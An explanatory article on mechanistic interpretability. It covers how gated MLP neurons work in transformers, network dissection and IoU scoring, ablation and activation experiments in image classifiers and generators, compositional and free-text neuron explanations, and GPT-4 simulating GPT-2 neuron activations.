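# Network dissection and perturbation as ways to find out what single neurons do in language models

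## What a neuron is in a language model, and what it means to give it a role

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment (a *token*) that could come next. Engineers choose the network's shape and the training procedure, but they don't write the rules it uses to predict. Training sets the billions of numbers, or *weights*, on which the output depends. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how the network produces its output by studying those weights and the values that appear while it runs. Much of the field's history consists of attempts to work out what single neurons do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), goes back to studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected recurrent networks (an older kind of language network) by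 hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

Researchers now assign roles to neurons in two main ways. The first is to record when a neuron is active and look for a concept that is present in the same places. The best-known method of this kind is *network dissection*, which began with image networks. The second, called *perturbation*, is to change the neuron by overwriting its value or editing its weights, then measure what happens to the output. These two kinds of evidence support different conclusions, mostly because of what a neuron computes.

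### The MLP block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps one long list of numbers, the *residual stream*. It starts out as a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer then adds to it twice. First an attention block adds information from other positions in the text. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block, adds the result of a calculation on that one position alone. After layer ℓ the stream is therefore a plain sum:

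h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention output_k + MLP output_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

After the last layer one more matrix, the *unembedding*, turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP block. Most recent open models use a gated block with three weight matrices, named gate, up and down, which Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write out neuron by neuron. Let x be the residual stream after a normalisation step that brings it to a standard size. Multiplying x by row i of the gate matrix gives a number g_i, and multiplying it by row i of the up matrix gives a number u_i. The activation of neuron i is

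a_i = σ(g_i) · u_i

where σ is a fixed curve (SiLU or GELU, depending on the model) that stays close to zero for clearly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The block then multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's own column of the down matrix and adds everything up:

MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i · W_down[:, i]

The gate works roughly as a switch, and the up part sets the sign of the activation. With SiLU, g = 3 and u = 2 give an activation of about 5.7, so the block adds 5.7 times the neuron's column to the residual stream. If u is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7 and the block subtracts the same amount. If g is −3 and u is 2, the activation is about −0.3 and the neuron has almost no effect.

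The sign of a gated neuron's activation matters because a description that ignores negative activations may miss half of what the neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common, nearly always with the gate positive, so they count every neuron as two units. Neurons in the older GPT-2 family, the subject of *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), have no gate. Each has a single input vector, and its activation, σ(w_in · x + b), never falls far below zero, so a description of it can safely ignore the negative side.

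Google's open Gemma models, which appear often in this research, normalise a second time after the MLP block. The vector that reaches the residual stream is therefore the neuron's column with each coordinate rescaled, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes for Gemma 2. Normalising also divides by the size of the block's whole output, so the final size of one neuron's contribution depends a little on the activations of all the other neurons in the layer.

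Language models have too many neurons for anyone to inspect by hand. Gemma 3 4B, a small model by current standards, has 34 layers, and the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page gives each MLP block a width of 10,240. That makes 348,160 neurons, each with its own activation at every token. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers of 28,672 neurons for Llama-3.1-70B, or about 2.3 million in total. Mixture-of-experts models, which split the MLP into many small blocks and use only a few of them on any one token, have even more. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, for example, has 131,584 neurons in a single layer.

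### The input side and the output side

In the formula, the gate and up rows determine which residual streams make the neuron active, and the down column determines what the neuron adds once it is active. The phrase "what the neuron does" doesn't distinguish between the two. Training sets the three vectors separately, and the architecture doesn't force the output to resemble the input.

Sometimes one label describes both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. Neuron 7312 in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B is most active on words like "apologies" and "apology". To see what a neuron adds, researchers commonly multiply its column of the down-projection matrix by the unembedding matrix and look at which tokens gain most. For this neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski got "apologize", "apology" and "apologies".

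In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) measured how common this is in 12 models, using only the weights. They took the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones, −1 for opposite ones) between each neuron's output vector and its two input vectors, and counted values above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a match. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 25% of neurons matched, rising to about half in layers 7 to 11. Most of the matching neurons add more of a direction already in the stream, but some in the last few layers remove it instead. By this cutoff, the other 75% write something else, but the cutoff is a choice and the plots show no cluster of neurons at exactly zero, so many of those outputs are probably somewhat related to the input.

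One of their case studies, from the model OLMo-7B, shows how far apart the two sides can be. The input weights of neuron 10900 in layer 29 pick out positions where the model is leaning towards words such as "today" or "nowadays" and is not leaning towards "these". When that happens, the neuron pushes up "these", which makes sense if the text is about to say "these days". Someone who labelled this neuron from the texts that activate it might write "talk about the present". Someone who looked at its output would write "the word *these*". Both are correct, and neither would let you guess the other. (Gerstner and Schütze picked their cases for being easy to read, all from the last layers, so a typical neuron is likely to be messier.)

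A gated neuron has two input vectors, the gate and up vectors, which are nearly perpendicular in most neurons but often detect a single concept together. For example, if the gate vector is (1, 0) and the up vector is (0, 1), both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1), so a concept along (1, 1) aligns with both. The neuron is strongly positive only when the input aligns with both vectors, which is a narrower region than either would pick out alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. Shabalin and Piotrowski reach a similar conclusion using calculus. When the gate is well open, the direction that raises a_i fastest is approximately u_i times the gate row plus g_i times the up row. If g_i and u_i are of similar size, this points along the sum of the two rows. For negative activations, the relevant direction is their difference. A strongly active gated neuron therefore has, to a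 good approximation, one input direction per sign.

### Why neurons are natural coordinates

The residual stream is also a list of numbers, 2,560 of them in Gemma 3 4B. Why not study those one by one?

The choice of axes in the residual stream is close to arbitrary. Suppose someone rotates the whole residual stream, and also rotates every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, so that the rotations cancel. Every coordinate now holds a different number, but the model's predictions are exactly the same. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the condition that makes this work, which is that RMSNorm, the normalisation step in most current models, commutes with rotation (the order of the two makes no difference). If coordinate 17 can be replaced with a mixture of all 2,560 coordinates without changing the predictions, there is little reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean something.

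The same trick fails inside the MLP block because σ acts on each neuron separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the general argument, but two neurons are enough to illustrate it. Suppose σ keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which σ leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation no longer cancels, so the axes are part of what the network computes. Researchers call such axes a *privileged basis*.

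Experiments support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject ("The parents *are*"). They needed about a hundredth as many neurons as coordinates of the MLP block's output, which is one matrix multiplication later. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starting points, and found that their residual stream coordinates differed by what looked like a random rotation.

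The contrast is not absolute. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some preferred axes do emerge in the residual stream, which earlier work attributes to Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it updates each coordinate separately. Neurons also have some freedom of scale, since doubling a neuron's up row and halving its down column doubles its activation but leaves the model's output unchanged. An activation of 5 in one neuron therefore can't be meaningfully compared with an activation of 2 in another without taking the lengths of their down columns into account.

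### Directions and polysemantic neurons

A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to align with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The alternative is a *direction*, a weighted combination of many neurons or residual-stream coordinates treated as a single variable. Its value is Σ w_i h_i, where the h_i are the coordinates and the w_i are fixed weights. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In the standard example, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream could steer a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that works does not show that it is the only place where the model represents refusal, and the same caution applies to neurons.

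A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. Neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is active when the model has to translate the Russian word for "red", and also on "transparent", "visible" and "display". Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron affect the model's behaviour on each of the concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski have such evidence for "red", where ablation experiments implicate neuron 5039 together with a second neuron, but for "transparent" they show only that the neuron is active. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Researchers train tools such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders to separate these features. A neuron's highest activations often share a theme that fades at lower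 activations, so the neuron can look less mixed when only the highest are examined.

### From "responds to X" to "no other set would do"

Recording activations, which leaves the model unchanged, can show that a neuron's activity is correlated with a concept. But a neuron may be active on every mention of a colour and still not affect the output, because later layers don't use what it adds or another neuron cancels it. Intervening on the neuron shows whether it has an effect, but not when it is normally active, and a crude enough change will damage the behaviour being studied simply by damaging everything. Barez and colleagues require both kinds of evidence. They would call a neuron a "blue" neuron only if its activation is large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if manipulating it shifts blue-related output.

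We can split this further into five claims about a neuron and a concept or behaviour X, ordered roughly from weak to strong.

1. The neuron responds to X: the texts on which it is most active contain X.
2. The neuron predicts X: on fresh examples, its activation is enough to tell whether X is present.
3. Changing the neuron changes the model's behaviour on X.
4. Changing the neuron changes little else.
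5. No other set of neurons would do as well.

The claims in this list become more ambitious, but a later claim does not necessarily imply the earlier ones. For example, a neuron can predict a phrase without responding mainly to it. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that could detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", in a test where the wrong answers contained one of the two words without the other. The chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the text on which each chosen neuron was most active almost never contained the phrase. The neuron's activation separated the test examples, but in ordinary text the neuron was mostly active on other things, so it would be wrong to call it a "social security" neuron.

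The same researchers' work on distress shows what evidence claims about intervention require. Gemma 3 27B starts to produce frustrated replies when a user gives it impossible puzzles and keeps rejecting its answers. The researchers selected 41 neurons that seemed to be involved and multiplied each one's down column by −4, so that the neurons wrote the opposite of their usual output, four times as strongly. The share of conversations that a judge model rated as clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%. This is decent evidence that changing the 41 neurons together changes the behaviour, but it doesn't show the effect of any single neuron. Scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which test general knowledge and truthfulness, stayed the same to three decimal places. This supports the claim that the intervention changes little else, but only for what those two tests measure. They would probably miss other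 changes, such as the model no longer apologising when it should.

That experiment doesn't show that another set of neurons would have done worse. Shabalin and Piotrowski expect that removing a single direction from the model would work at least as well. Arora and colleagues come closer to the strongest claim with two measurements. They first keep a chosen set of neurons and replace the activation of every other neuron with its average. If the behaviour survives, the set is sufficient. Then they average out the set and keep the rest. If the behaviour disappears, the set is necessary. Passing both tests is strong evidence for the set over alternatives that share none of its neurons, but much weaker evidence for it over alternatives that share most of them. There are too many of these overlapping sets to check, since Gemma 3 4B has about 61 billion possible pairs of neurons alone. Researchers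 can instead compare their set with a few serious alternatives, such as random neurons, neurons selected by another method, or a direction.

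## Matching a unit's activity to labelled concepts (network dissection)

Network dissection labels a unit by comparing the places where the unit is most active with the places where a concept is present. By itself, it can support only the first two of the five claims above, that a neuron responds to X and that it predicts X. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image network. A unit in such a network is a *channel*, a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, so it has a grid of activations for each image. Earlier researchers had looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and written down what the patches had in common. That takes too long for networks with thousands of units.

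### The 2017 procedure

The method needs no training, only a run of the network over labelled images and some counting.

1. *Collect concepts.* Bau and colleagues merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though textures and scenes apply to a whole image. One pixel can have several labels, such as "black", "leg" and "cat".
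2. *Record activations.* They ran every image through the network and stored each unit's grid.
3. *Set a threshold for each unit.* For unit k they chose the value T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
4. *Make a mask.* The grid is coarser than the image, so they enlarged it to image size by interpolation and marked every pixel where the unit reached T_k.
5. *Compare masks.* For every unit k and concept c they computed the intersection over union, where M_k is the unit's mask, L_c is the concept's mask and the sums run over the images that have labels of that kind:

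   IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_k ∪ L_c|

6. *Assign a label.* The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label if that IoU is above 0.04. Otherwise the unit gets no label.

To compare whole layers, they counted the different concepts that at least one unit detects, which they call *unique detectors*.

Bau et al. also checked the labels against human judgement. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise places, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. For those 194, raters accepted 71% of the labels from dissection and 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Units there respond to simple patterns, and the Broden dataset has few labels for those.

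The choice of threshold affects which label a unit gets. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried values other than 0.5% and found that looser thresholds produced more general labels, such as colours and textures. One unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the 0.5% threshold, but at a looser one the best label for both was "brown". The specific and general labels are both correct, because each unit responds strongly to one kind of brown thing and somewhat to brown things in general, and the threshold determines which of these responses the label describes.

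### What an IoU of 0.087 means

The same arithmetic works for text if tokens take the place of pixels. Suppose we run a language model over 1,000,000 tokens and mark the 5,000 (0.5%) on which a neuron is most active. A concept, say place names, covers 20,000 tokens, and the two sets share 2,000. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000, so

IoU = 2,000 / 23,000 ≈ 0.087

This IoU is more than twice the cutoff of 0.04, so the neuron counts as a place-name detector. But only 2,000 of its 5,000 activations (40%) are on place names, and they cover only 10% of the place names. An unrelated neuron would share about 100 tokens with the concept and have an IoU of about 0.004. The match is far better than chance, but "place-name neuron" would still be a misleading name. A neuron could also pass the cutoff with only 962 shared tokens, in which case 19% of its activations would be on place names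 and they would cover 5% of the place names.

The fixed threshold also limits how high the score can go. A neuron whose 5,000 activations were all on place names would have an IoU of 5,000/20,000, or 0.25. If a concept covered more than 125,000 tokens, the IoU would stay below 0.04 even for a neuron that was active only on that concept. It would also stay below 0.04 for a concept with fewer than 200 tokens, even if the neuron was active on all of them, because more than 4,800 of its activations would fall elsewhere. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the concept is, and it helps to also report the share of the neuron's activations that fall on the concept and the share of the concept's tokens that activate the neuron.

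### The rotation experiment

With 1,197 concepts to choose from, perhaps any direction in a layer would match one. If so, we would learn little about a unit from its label. This was plausible in 2017, because earlier work had found single units no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations at each position of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix, which turned each coordinate into a random weighted mix of all 256 units. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it. They dissected the mixtures as if they were units and found 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one for places and one for objects, and the number of detectors fell in both. They also retrained the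 later layers of the places network separately on rotated and unrotated activations and got almost the same accuracy (51.7% and 51.9%).

This is good evidence that training aligns concepts with the units' own axes, as one would expect if those axes are a privileged basis. It is weaker evidence that single units are the best place to look for a concept, because the comparison was with random directions, and a direction fitted to a particular concept would be a much stronger baseline.

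The experiment also shows that how easily a network's units can be labelled is separate from how well the network does its task. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, gave a similar result. The AlexNet trained with it had far fewer detectors than the one trained without it, but was slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). Further training can also change a unit's label. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the places network to recognise objects, only 135 of its 256 units kept their label. When they retrained an object network to recognise places, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector.

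### Removing units and switching them on

A label from dissection doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this by combining dissection with interventions, first in a scene classifier and then in an image generator.

The classifier was VGG-16, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The threshold now let through the top 1% of positions, and the concept masks now came from a segmentation network, a model that labels every pixel of an image, so 1,825 concepts could be tested on images that nobody had outlined by hand. Units in the last convolutional layer, which has 512 of them, matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Many of these concepts matched more than one unit.

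One of these units, number 150, detects airplanes, although the training data had only scene labels such as "runway" and "hangar". Its IoU is just 0.09. Yet a simple threshold on its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a different image collection, with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%). IoU measures how well a unit covers the airplane's outline, which it can do badly even if it is good at telling whether a picture contains an airplane. The segmentation network also had a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects when tested against human labels, so its errors probably explain some of the disagreement.

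Next they removed units by forcing their activations to zero, without retraining. They measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four units whose individual removal did most damage had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing those four together lowered the accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. They then tried larger sets:

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
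|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The pattern held for the other scenes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. The researchers chose the units using training images and measured accuracy on new ones, so the result isn't an accident of how they chose the units.

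Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Ski resorts make up 1 in 365 of the test images, so getting all of them wrong could account for at most 0.27 points. More than half of the loss was therefore on other scenes, though it was slight when spread over 364 classes. A bigger limitation is that Bau and colleagues chose these units by their effect on ski resorts and looked at the labels afterwards. The result shows that the units that matter for ski resorts have sensible labels, but it doesn't show that removing the snow unit stops the network from recognising snow.

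The experiments on image generators come closer to that, because units were chosen by label. The generators were generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce new images that resemble a training set. A generator has no input picture to detect things in, so each unit's activations were compared with the objects in the output picture. In one layer of a generator of kitchens, 19 units matched objects, 41 matched parts, 6 matched colours and one matched a material. The activation of a window unit correctly predicted whether the finished picture would have a large window 78.2% of the time, but some pictures had windows although the unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce windows too.

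In a generator of church scenes, setting the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees to zero reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% over 10,000 images. The buildings remained, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. Forcing the 20 best door units to a high activation at a chosen spot added a door whose size and style suited the building. This worked most easily where there was already a window, and almost never in the sky or on a tree.

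So the labels predicted what these units would do when someone changed them, which supports the third claim in the list. But this evidence is for sets of 20 units, and nearly half of the tree area remained. The door result also shows that the effect of changing units can depend on the rest of the picture, so testing only one place could easily have suggested that the door units do nothing.

Bau and colleagues described two uses for such labels. The first was to examine how a classifier is fooled. They altered photographs imperceptibly so that the classifier would mislabel them, and the activations that changed most were in units important for the true class and the false one. When a ski resort was mistaken for a bedroom, activity fell in units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. The second use was a painting program in which a user brushes a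 concept such as "dome" onto a picture and the program activates 20 matching units at that spot.

### From pixels to words

Text has no pixels to outline, so researchers applying this approach to language have to decide whether to treat a token, a phrase or a whole sentence as a region. They also need a list of concepts, and language has no obvious equivalent of Broden.

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) took concepts from the training text instead of using a fixed list. They studied convolutional networks that read text character by character and were trained either to classify reviews and news or to translate. For each unit, they found the ten training sentences with the highest average activation and split them into phrases, words and morphemes (meaningful parts of words, such as the "s" in "balls"), which served as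 candidate labels. They repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average sentence ("the ball the ball the ball"), ran the result through the network, and recorded the unit's activation. The three candidates with the highest activations became the unit's labels. One unit's labels were "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another's were "what", "who" and "where".

Each candidate phrase is repeated so that all candidates have the same length, because the two methods tried first favoured long phrases. The first was pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association, which compares how often a phrase appears in the top sentences with how often it appears overall. It favoured long phrases because almost any long phrase is rare elsewhere. The second method blanked out a phrase and measured how far the activation fell. It favoured long phrases because blanking out "hit the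 ball" removes more text than blanking out "hit".

To test the labels, Na and colleagues compared a unit's average activation on text containing its labels with its average on training sentences without them. The difference was largest for text that repeated a label, as expected, because they had chosen the labels that did well on such text. Ordinary training sentences that contain a label are a fairer test. The difference was smaller for these, but still clearly larger than for random sentences. Unlike network dissection, this method has no cutoff, so every unit gets three labels even if none fits well. It also handles abstract properties only indirectly. For example, one unit's top sentences shared a sentiment, and its labels were phrases like "absolute worst place".

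The same counting method works for the MLP neurons of a transformer, but it needs adjusting for two features of these models. First, a gated neuron's positive and negative activations each need their own threshold and label. Second, a model that predicts the next token computes each activation only from the text so far, so a neuron that detects the phrase "social security" can't recognise it before the second word. If the concept mask includes both words (and each is one token), a neuron that activates only on the second word has an IoU of at most 0.5, even if it does so every time the phrase appears.

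*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats scoring pixels in image networks and scoring tokens in language models as the same calculation. One of its examples is Gurnee and colleagues (2023), who used the F1 score to compare language-model activations with labelled tokens. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. In the place-name example, F1 is 0.16. Other researchers have had a language model write a free-text description instead of using a fixed list of labels.

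### Logical combinations of concepts

A single label can be too narrow or too broad even when the unit responds quite consistently. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) gives the example of unit 106 in the image classifier ResNet-18. Its best label in ordinary dissection is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. But the unit also responds to baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, and a formula that joins these with OR and excludes football fields has an IoU of 0.17. "Sports field" describes the unit better than "bullring", but the concept list didn't include it.

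They search for such formulas by starting with the ten single concepts with the highest IoU, joining each to every concept on the list with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeping the ten best results and repeating. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. They then read the formulas for 128 units. In 69% of these, the concepts formed a coherent group, such as towers or things with vertical rails. The other 31% were polysemantic. The line between these groups depends on human judgement, since "cradle or bus or fire escape" can look like a random list even though all three have vertical rails.

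Mu and Andreas applied the same search to a language model, a recurrent network followed by an MLP, which they had trained on sentence inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The region is now the entire pair, and a neuron is active on a pair if its activation is above zero. The concepts are whether the premise or the hypothesis contains a particular word from the 2,000 most common or a given part of speech, and how many words the two share. An additional operator groups a word with its five nearest neighbours in meaning.

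Many of the neurons followed crude cues. One was active when the hypothesis contained "sitting", "eating" or "sleeping", and it pushed the model towards "contradiction". Another responded to "nobody" in the hypothesis. Mu and Andreas used these cues to predict mistakes. Given a premise about three women preparing a meal, the model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither supports nor rules out, the model answered "contradiction". They did something similar with images. One unit that favoured "clean room" also responded to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room". These tests change the input, so they affect many neurons at once. They show that a label can help to predict the model's behaviour, but not how much of the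 effect passes through the labelled neuron.

In the image classifier, predictions were more accurate on inputs where a well-explained unit was active (correlation 0.31 between IoU and accuracy), but in the inference model they were less accurate (−0.60). The concept list for the inference model contained only shallow facts about words, so the neurons that matched it best responded to shallow cues.

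A neuron can also score high without detecting a specific concept. One neuron in the inference model had an IoU of 0.586, far above most others, but most sentence pairs satisfy its formula, which requires a noun in the premise and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Mu and Andreas list this neuron as unclear. If a neuron is active on 58% of inputs, a concept that is always present has an IoU of 0.58 with it. The original 0.5% threshold prevents this, but Mu and Andreas didn't use it for the inference model.

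### Other ways to score a label

There is a problem with using IoU to compare short labels and long formulas, which is that the search picks the formula with the highest IoU in the first place. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, proposed a separate score for this comparison. Detection Accuracy is the share of images containing the concept in which the unit's active region overlaps it at all:

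Detection Accuracy = (images where the unit's active region touches the concept) / (images that contain the concept)

Makinwa and colleagues compared single concepts with three-concept formulas in four image networks. The formula scored higher on IoU for at least 99.8% of units in every network, but higher on their own score, Detection Accuracy, for only 43% to 61%. Detection Accuracy was also more closely related to whether the network classified an image correctly. For single concepts, on images that had both the concept and an active unit, its correlation with accuracy was 0.58, compared with 0.04 for IoU. But it worked poorly for choosing labels. When they used it to select the best label at each step of the search, about 86% of the units in ResNet-18 ended up with a single concept, and the correlations with accuracy fell. It worked better as a rule for when to stop adding concepts.

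One reason to be careful is that Detection Accuracy ignores what else the unit responds to. An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why this matters. Suppose a unit is active on pets, and the test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label on which the unit is active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
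| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The first column can't separate "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and the second can't separate it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Detection Accuracy is a version of the second column. Only IoU picks out the right label. People who judge a label from a unit's top examples are using the first column, so they will tend to accept labels that are too general.

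Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any score. They randomly delete half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, or add extra labels, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases. Of the 18 scores they tried on image and language models, only five passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. They regard passing as a minimum requirement. IoU's pass suggests that it is a reasonable way to rank labels, but doesn't show how high an IoU should be to justify labelling a unit.

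### Objections to network dissection

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that networks represent human concepts in single units. He complains that the 2017 paper gives no reason for its cutoff of 0.04, and that even its best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. According to the 2017 paper, the cutoff changes how many units count as detectors but not which networks have more of them. This is a fair defence of comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit deserves its label. The low IoU seems less damaging, because a threshold that keeps 0.5% of positions rules out high scores for any concept that covers much more than that. The airplane unit was a decent classifier with an IoU of 0.09.

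Freiesleben also objects that few concepts and units match. Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit, while "airplane" alone had up to 37, and only a small fraction of the units passed the cutoff. That small fraction seems slightly at odds with the mean score of 0.059 that Mu and Andreas found in ResNet-18, though ResNet-18 is a smaller network and many of its units could have low scores despite that mean.

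Zhou and colleagues had already acknowledged several reasons for missing matches. A unit with a clear role can go unlabelled because its concept isn't in Broden ("the corner of a room" is one of their examples), or because it detects something much more specific than the available label, such as the leg of a wooden stool. The method also misses any concept that the network represents across several units. The 37 airplane units may be less alike than their shared label suggests. Mu and Andreas found that only 42% of single-concept labels in ResNet-18 belonged to just one unit, compared with 97% of formulas with up to three concepts.

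Freiesleben's most serious objection is that network dissection doesn't test whether removing a unit also removes what the concept contributes to the prediction. He argues that a unit must meet this condition, as well as being active in the right places, to represent a concept. The researchers largely agree with him. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) starts from an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class does no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others. According to Freiesleben, follow-up work from 2018 found an average loss of around 8% for a single class, with one extreme case of 50%. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units would barely affect how well ResNet detects airplanes.

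Nobody in these studies ran that test, but the 2020 results make his guess look too pessimistic for sets of units, since removing 20 of 512 units brought accuracy on the average scene class close to chance. The results are much weaker evidence against his guess for single units. Even in the ski resort example, the 17-point drop in accuracy came from removing four units together. The tree and door experiments give the strongest evidence that a unit's label matches its effect, but they used image generators and changed units in groups of 20.

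## Written descriptions of neurons and tests of whether they are true

Network dissection can only return labels from a list written beforehand. In 2022, researchers began to replace the list with free text, so that any unit could have its own description. Free text can describe concepts missing from the list, but the descriptions are harder to check. An image collection may have outlines for "grass", but probably not for "grass near animals", which one unit in a scene classifier detected.

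That unit comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), in which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MILAN, a system for describing units in image networks. They represented each unit by the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked, and paid people to describe what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks. They then trained a captioning model on these descriptions and used it to describe units in other networks.

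People often write descriptions that are correct but too general, such as "text" for a unit that responds to text on screens. MILAN therefore looks for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information with the unit's set of regions E:

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. Suppose people would write "text" for these regions 30% of the time and "text on screens" 10% of the time, but use "text" for 10% of all units and "text on screens" for only 0.01%. The ratios are 3 and 1,000, so the specific description wins. (In practice Hernandez and colleagues gave the second term a fifth of its full weight, because the full penalty on common words such as "the" produced clumsy sentences.)

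MILAN's descriptions agreed better with human ones than network dissection's labels did on four networks that MILAN had not trained on. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, while dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. Some of that gap is probably due to style, since MILAN learned from the same kind of sentences that it was scored against. MILAN also tended to fail on units that responded to a mix of things. For example, its description of a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

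### Using GPT-4 to describe GPT-2

For language models, the best-known version of this idea comes from a team at OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who later reran the method, set out the steps:

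1. *Record.* Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and store every neuron's activation on every token.
2. *Describe.* Take the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, list each token with its activation, and ask GPT-4 for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. *Simulate.* Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, but not the real activations, and have it predict the activation on every token.
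4. *Score.* Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a neuron is active on one token of a seven-token sentence, and the simulator predicts that activation correctly but also predicts the same activation on one other token. The correlation is then about 0.65.

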